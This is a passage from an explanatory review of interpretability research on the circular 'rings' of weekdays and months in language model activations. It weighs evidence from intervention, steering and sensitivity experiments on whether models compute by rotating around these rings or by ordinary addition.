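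The details of the ring offer better tests. Co-occurrence predicts that seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" line up with particular months, as Prieto and colleagues found for "Christmas" and "summer" in their autoencoder. Calendar arithmetic does not predict this. Co-occurrence also predicts specific irregularities. In Storan and colleagues' Wikipedia sample, the two eigenvalues for the yearly wave differed enough to make the ring about 17% longer than it is wide. If a language model's ring were stretched in the same direction, arithmetic would be hard pressed to explain it.

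Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia fit the arrangement of the months in Gemma, which suggests that co-occurrence is enough to produce the basic shape. Researchers could test whether arithmetic adds anything by following a model through training. In modular addition, the circle appeared as the network began to solve new sums. If the ring of months appears well before a language model can do calendar arithmetic, that arithmetic cannot have created it. A model could also learn to use a ring that co-occurrence had already produced, so showing that the finished model calculates with the ring would not establish how the ring formed.

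## Whether language models use the circles to compute

Word statistics can arrange the months in a ring even if a model never computes with it, so separate evidence is needed that the ring exists, that it is continuous, and that the model uses it. The ring exists if the activations for the months lie in calendar order around a loop. PCA plots and distance measurements can test only this first claim. The ring is continuous if the positions between neighbouring members also have meaning, as Olah's "midnight on Tuesday" would between Tuesday and Wednesday in a ring of weekdays. Testing this requires finding out what those positions represent. The model uses the ring if moving an activation around it changes the output as the shape predicts, which can be tested only by intervening on the activations.

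### Writing a different day onto the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether language models use the circles by giving them calendar arithmetic. The 49 weekday questions asked which day comes one to seven days after a given day ("Two days from Monday is"). The 144 month questions did the same with one to twelve months. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right day or month a higher score than any other. The table gives the number of correct answers and the number expected from guessing.

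| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the rings but answers the calendar questions no better than chance. This kind of arithmetic therefore cannot have created its rings, and co-occurrence is the more likely source. Mistral and Llama can answer the calendar questions but fail the same problems in mathematical notation, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

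The researchers then changed the starting day or month inside Mistral and Llama:

1. They took the activations at the token for the starting day and kept the five largest principal components.
2. They fitted a linear map from these components to a unit circle, with day k at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). For months, they divided by 12.
3. In a given prompt, they replaced the day's position on this circle with that of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts.
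4. They let the model finish and compared the scores of the old and new answers.

For example, if the prompt is "Two days from Monday is", replacing Monday's position on the circle with Thursday's should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. The researchers tried every other day or month for each prompt, making 294 replacements for weekdays and 1,584 for months at each layer.

In the early layers, changing the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect was clearest for weekdays and disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt. Changing the circle usually also had more effect than replacing all five principal components, but that comparison is uneven because the circle intervention set the rest of the activation to its average, while replacing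 the components left any remaining traces of the old day in place.

The SAE search had found its weekday plane without using these prompts, and intervening on that plane also changed the model's answers. At layer 8 of Mistral, the old answer's score fell to an average of 2.01 below the new one's, compared with 2.58 for the circle fitted to the prompts. When applied at layer 6, the SAE plane from layer 8 still gave a gap of 2.32, while the fitted circle from layer 8 had almost no effect. The model therefore uses the SAE plane, which is not just a pattern in the SAE.

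These results show that later layers can get the day from two dimensions, but not that the model adds by rotating around the circle. The model could use each position only as a label for a day and do the arithmetic elsewhere, and replacing the position would still change the answer in the same way.

Engels and colleagues also wrote positions inside and outside the circle into layer 5 of Mistral, and found that the top answer depended mainly on the angle. But the top answer is always one of seven days, so a map of it would consist of sectors even if the angles between the days meant nothing.

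### Six months after August

A language model could work out which month is six months after August in at least two ways. It could add angles, as small networks do in modular addition, since half a turn from August on a circle of months leads to February. Or it could add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the second method.

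The researchers first located the calculation with a method called distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions, at a chosen layer and token, that carry one quantity in a calculation. For example, two prompts might be "six months after October" and "two months after April". If the directions carry the starting month, copying the part of the activation along them from the first prompt into the second should change the answer from June to December. The researchers trained a separate set of directions for each quantity in each task. The tasks covered months, weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary addition.

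The results from all four tasks pointed to the block of neurons in layer 18 at the last token of the prompt. Just before this block, replacing the starting month worked in 93% of test pairs, and replacing the interval worked in 98%. Just after it, replacing the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but replacing the result now worked in 85% of pairs. The block apparently combines the starting month and the interval.

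Using the same fitting procedure as Engels and colleagues, the researchers found a ring of months at the token for the starting month in every part of the network, but no reliable ring for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The procedure uses only the five largest principal components, so they could have missed a ring with little variance.

Better evidence comes from copying results between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" at layer 18 into a prompt about months, the model tended to answer February. Such transfers succeeded at least 40% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks, and for months they succeeded about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly. In the other direction, copying the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt produced 14. Transfers in this direction worked in over 60% of cases,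 counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and the model never answered with a month.

Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, so they are the same point on a ring of months, but after the transfer the model gave different numbers for them. For prompts that the model had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the transfer revealed the correct sum (here, 30) 63% of the time. The errors therefore often arose in converting the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model makes that conversion.

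They also point to the pattern of mistakes. Rotation would treat "four months after January" and "four months after November" alike, but Llama was much less accurate when the answer passed the end of the cycle:

| Task | Answer stays within the cycle | Answer passes the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

These questions included intervals of up to two full cycles. For months, the gap remains when the interval is at most twelve, since the model correctly answered about two thirds of those questions that pass December. But 78 of the 144 month questions in the earlier experiment also pass December, and Llama 3 8B answered at least 77 of them correctly. The two experiments used different wording, scoring rules and versions of Llama, so the errors on questions that pass December may depend on those differences. The transfers between tasks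 are more direct evidence of how the model calculates.

The evidence for weekdays is less clear because we don't know which number the model assigns to each day. The transfers fit best with Monday as 5 instead of 1, while another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers chose these numberings after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the days. People also disagree about which day comes first, so the days may have no fixed numbers in text.

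### Circles for numbers

Llama's addition uses circles too, but they belong to numbers and not to months. The generalised helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) combines one straight-line coordinate with several circles, so that the number n has the coordinates

n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where T is the number of steps in one full turn. The circle with T = 10 records the last digit, and the one with T = 2 records whether the number is odd or even. As with modular addition in small networks, adding two numbers on any of these circles means adding their angles.

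For 6 + 8, the angles on the circle with T = 10 are 216 and 288 degrees. They add up to 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees, the angle for 4. The position on the circle with T = 2 corresponds to an even number. These two positions fit 4, 14, 24 and so on. A circle with T = 20 separates 4 from 14, and the calculation doesn't require a circle of twelve.

Feucht and colleagues found the same kind of circles in the calendar tasks. They fitted linear probes for the sine and cosine of each period to Llama's activations on ordinary addition, and the probes worked best for periods that suit decimal numbers (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100). When they applied the same probes to prompts about months, weekdays and hours, they found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

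The researchers tested whether the model uses these circles by turning the activation at layer 18 to the angles for a different sum. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over prompts, the changes worked in all the tasks, but only after the researchers increased each circle's radius tenfold. Even then, the changes largely failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". The circles influence the answer, but the need for such large changes suggests that the rest of the activation also matters.

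The experiments on single neurons are more convincing because they don't enlarge anything. Only 28 of the neurons in the layer-18 block, about 0.2%, wrote strongly to the directions that carry the sum in ordinary addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the others in the block reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors with large numbers. The neurons important for calendar and clock questions were all among these 28, except for one neuron for hours, which the researchers set aside.

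The neurons form groups, one for each period. Each neuron in a group responds to certain combinations of inputs and pushes the activation in its own direction in the plane of that group's circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the pushes in each plane add up to a vector that points to 22 on the circle.

A single circle with T = 100 could represent every number up to 100, but neighbouring numbers would be only 3.6 degrees apart. On the circle with T = 2, they are on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons for odd and even numbers, the model shifted probability from the correct month to the months next to it. Since addition with ordinary numbers produces these mistakes too, they are not good evidence of a calendar ring.

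These findings are compatible with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the starting month's token, before the model had copied the month to the end of the prompt. Later layers use the circle at that point to identify the month in the question. Llama 3.1 then adds numbers, and a circle reappears once the model has converted the sum into an answer. So the model uses the circle to identify months but apparently does not rotate around it to add them. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only forward steps in time, so the computation could differ in Mistral or for a question about the month before July.

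### Steering along fitted curves

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, argue for a closer link between shape and output. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at the last token in layer 28 of 32, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, which include a little probability for neighbouring answers. For weekdays, the second curve is also a loop in calendar order.

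Distances along the two curves matched closely, while straight-line distances between activations matched less well. The researchers then moved activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs were from the curve of ordinary outputs. A smaller distance means the model behaved more as it does without intervention.

| Answers | Correlation with output distances: curve / straight line | Average distance from ordinary outputs: curve / straight line |
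|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 |

Along the curve, probability moved from each answer to the next in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent answers, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the curve of ordinary outputs. The activations they found were closer to the activation curve than a straight line was. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The match was weakest for ages, where the values were 0.47 and 0.24.

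The curve does better than the straight line partly because it passes through the average activation for every day. Following it from Tuesday to Friday means going through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, where the model gives its ordinary answers for those days, while a straight line skips them. A path of straight segments joining each day's average to the next would also pass through them, so comparing that path with the curve would show whether the curvature itself matters.

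In another experiment, the model read a long random walk among 25 unrelated words that the researchers had placed on a grid. A fitted surface again matched the outputs, and changing one of its coordinates moved the predicted position along one axis of the grid but not the other. Co-occurrence in the model's training text cannot explain the surface's shape, although co-occurrence within the prompt could.

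These experiments show that the arrangement of answers in a late layer controls the output in an orderly way. Wurgaft and colleagues note that they manipulated outputs directly rather than the intermediate quantities in a calculation, so their results don't conflict with addition by ordinary numbers at layer 18. A smooth change in output between two days also doesn't show that the model itself ever uses the positions between them.

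### Seven steps around the weekday ring

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested those positions. They accept that the weekday ring exists but conclude that it behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous loop. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 8B, and they repeated some of the tests on Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL.

They used 20 everyday sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", with each of the seven days. At the token for the day in layer 2, they replaced the activation a with

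x = a + σ(u) − c

where c is the average activation for the day in the sentence and σ(u) is the point at position u on a smooth ring through all seven averages. They moved u around the ring in equal steps and recorded the effect at the end of the sentence.

Equal steps around the ring changed the output little near each day and much more between days. If every position on the ring were an equally meaningful time of the week, these steps should have had roughly equal effects. The contrast became stronger in later layers, so it does not arise only when the model converts its final activation into words.

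The researchers also measured sensitivity at each position. They calculated how much every coordinate yᵢ of the later activation changes in response to a tiny change in every coordinate xⱼ of the earlier one, and combined the results into one number:

√( Σᵢⱼ (∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ)² )

In Llama, this measure had seven minima, one at each day. The minima extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The next table shows how many times more sensitive the models were at points between days than at the days themselves.

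| Direction of the tiny change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction unrelated to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large differences are in the first row. They support the staircase because they show that the model switches between days over a short stretch of the ring. The argument that activations in the gaps are unnatural depends more on the other rows. Earlier work had found that models tend to be less sensitive around activations that ordinary text produces. The gaps in Llama are only 12% more sensitive than the days, and in GPT-2 XL there is almost no difference. Gupta and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

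The staircase might also arise because English has only seven names for days and none for points between them. To check, the researchers removed the day names from the possible outputs. The changes became smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Many of the tokens that followed the pattern most closely had nothing to do with weekdays.

### Why early and late steering give different pictures

Wurgaft and colleagues found smooth changes at layer 28, and Gupta and colleagues found steps at layer 2. The results differ partly because more processing follows layer 2. Near the end of the network, the activation determines the scores of the possible answers almost directly, so an activation halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday gives both days middling scores, and the model divides the probability between them. This would happen even if the model never produced such an activation itself. After a change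 at layer 2, many layers can still amplify some differences and suppress others, so the model can treat an activation slightly nearer to Tuesday as Tuesday.

The two experiments also changed different tokens. In a question such as "What day is two days after Monday?", the token "Monday" carries the starting day, and the last token of the prompt carries the answer in later layers. When Gupta and colleagues used such questions, changing the starting day's token produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never from layer 22 onwards. Changing the last token never worked before layer 18, but worked 83% of the time by layer 31. These layers fit well with where the other two teams located the copying and the addition.

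With these questions, moving around the ring at the starting day's token in layer 2 again changed the output in steps, while moving around it at the last token in layer 28 changed the output smoothly. Both descriptions of the interventions are therefore correct. The steps are better evidence about how the model treats a weekday it has read, because they include the effects of later layers. The smooth change mainly shows how the last few layers turn activations into probabilities.

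### Does the ring encode the time of day?

In earlier evidence for continuity, Engels and colleagues put "very early" or "very late" before each weekday and plotted the activations from layer 30 of Mistral. The early version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the late version closer to the day after. They took this as evidence that the circle represents continuous time, but they did not change the activations to test whether the model used these positions.

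Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with clock times, using sentences that gave an hour and then a day. The activations varied with the hour and with the day in almost completely different directions. The first principal component followed the hour, while the second and third contained the ring of days. The plane of the ring contained only 0.2% of the variation between the average activations for different hours.

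The remaining 0.2% did follow the earlier pattern, with early hours shifted towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. But the shift never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the hours from midnight to midnight filled the ring evenly, they would extend about 26 degrees on either side of each day. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size, so a shift around the ring need not be related to time.

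The most direct test used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The researchers moved the activation for the day up to halfway towards a neighbouring day, which would correspond to about twelve hours if positions between days on the ring represented times of day. The model's average predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes). Changes of the same size along the direction that separates "late" from "early", excluding the part that runs along the ring, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

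So the model represents the time of day and uses it, but almost entirely in directions outside the plane of the ring. The small shifts that Engels and colleagues saw are real, but they appear to be a side effect. A two-dimensional plot made them look more important than they are because it left out the direction in which the time of day mainly varies.

### Uncertain days and ordinary text

The gaps could instead represent uncertainty about which of two days is meant. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the strength of the preference and the distance between the days. As the preference weakened, the activation at the end of the sentence moved towards the centre of the ring, not around the ring towards the other day. With equal preference, it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence specified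 one day.

When the days were two or three apart, the activations clearly formed two groups, one in the direction of each day. For neighbouring days, which sit on either side of each gap in the ring, the groups were too close to separate cleanly. The experiment therefore rules out a path around the ring more firmly for uncertainty between Monday and Thursday than between Monday and Tuesday.

Finally, the researchers checked whether anything else filled the gaps, using nearly 50,000 short web page excerpts that each ended in the name of a day. The gaps did not look empty at first, because activations for the same day typically spread over 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart. To remove the effect of the surrounding text, the researchers ended each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations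 from each one. The spread fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters with gaps between them.

The preceding text therefore mostly shifts the whole ring without rotating it. But the gaps are empty only relative to the ring for the same text, and it is unknown whether later layers correct for this shift in a similar way. Each excerpt also ends at the day, which excludes phrases such as "Tuesday night", because a word that comes after the day can't affect the day's activation. The separate test with clock times covers some of what this leaves out.

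Weekdays may also be an unusually hard case for continuity, since there are only seven. Other curves have inputs at many more positions, such as the loop of 365 dates in the text embeddings that Modell and colleagues studied. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to weekdays and leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. Researchers could compare the activations for intermediate shades of colour with the fitted curve, then check whether moving along the curve in an early layer changes the model's answers gradually or in steps.
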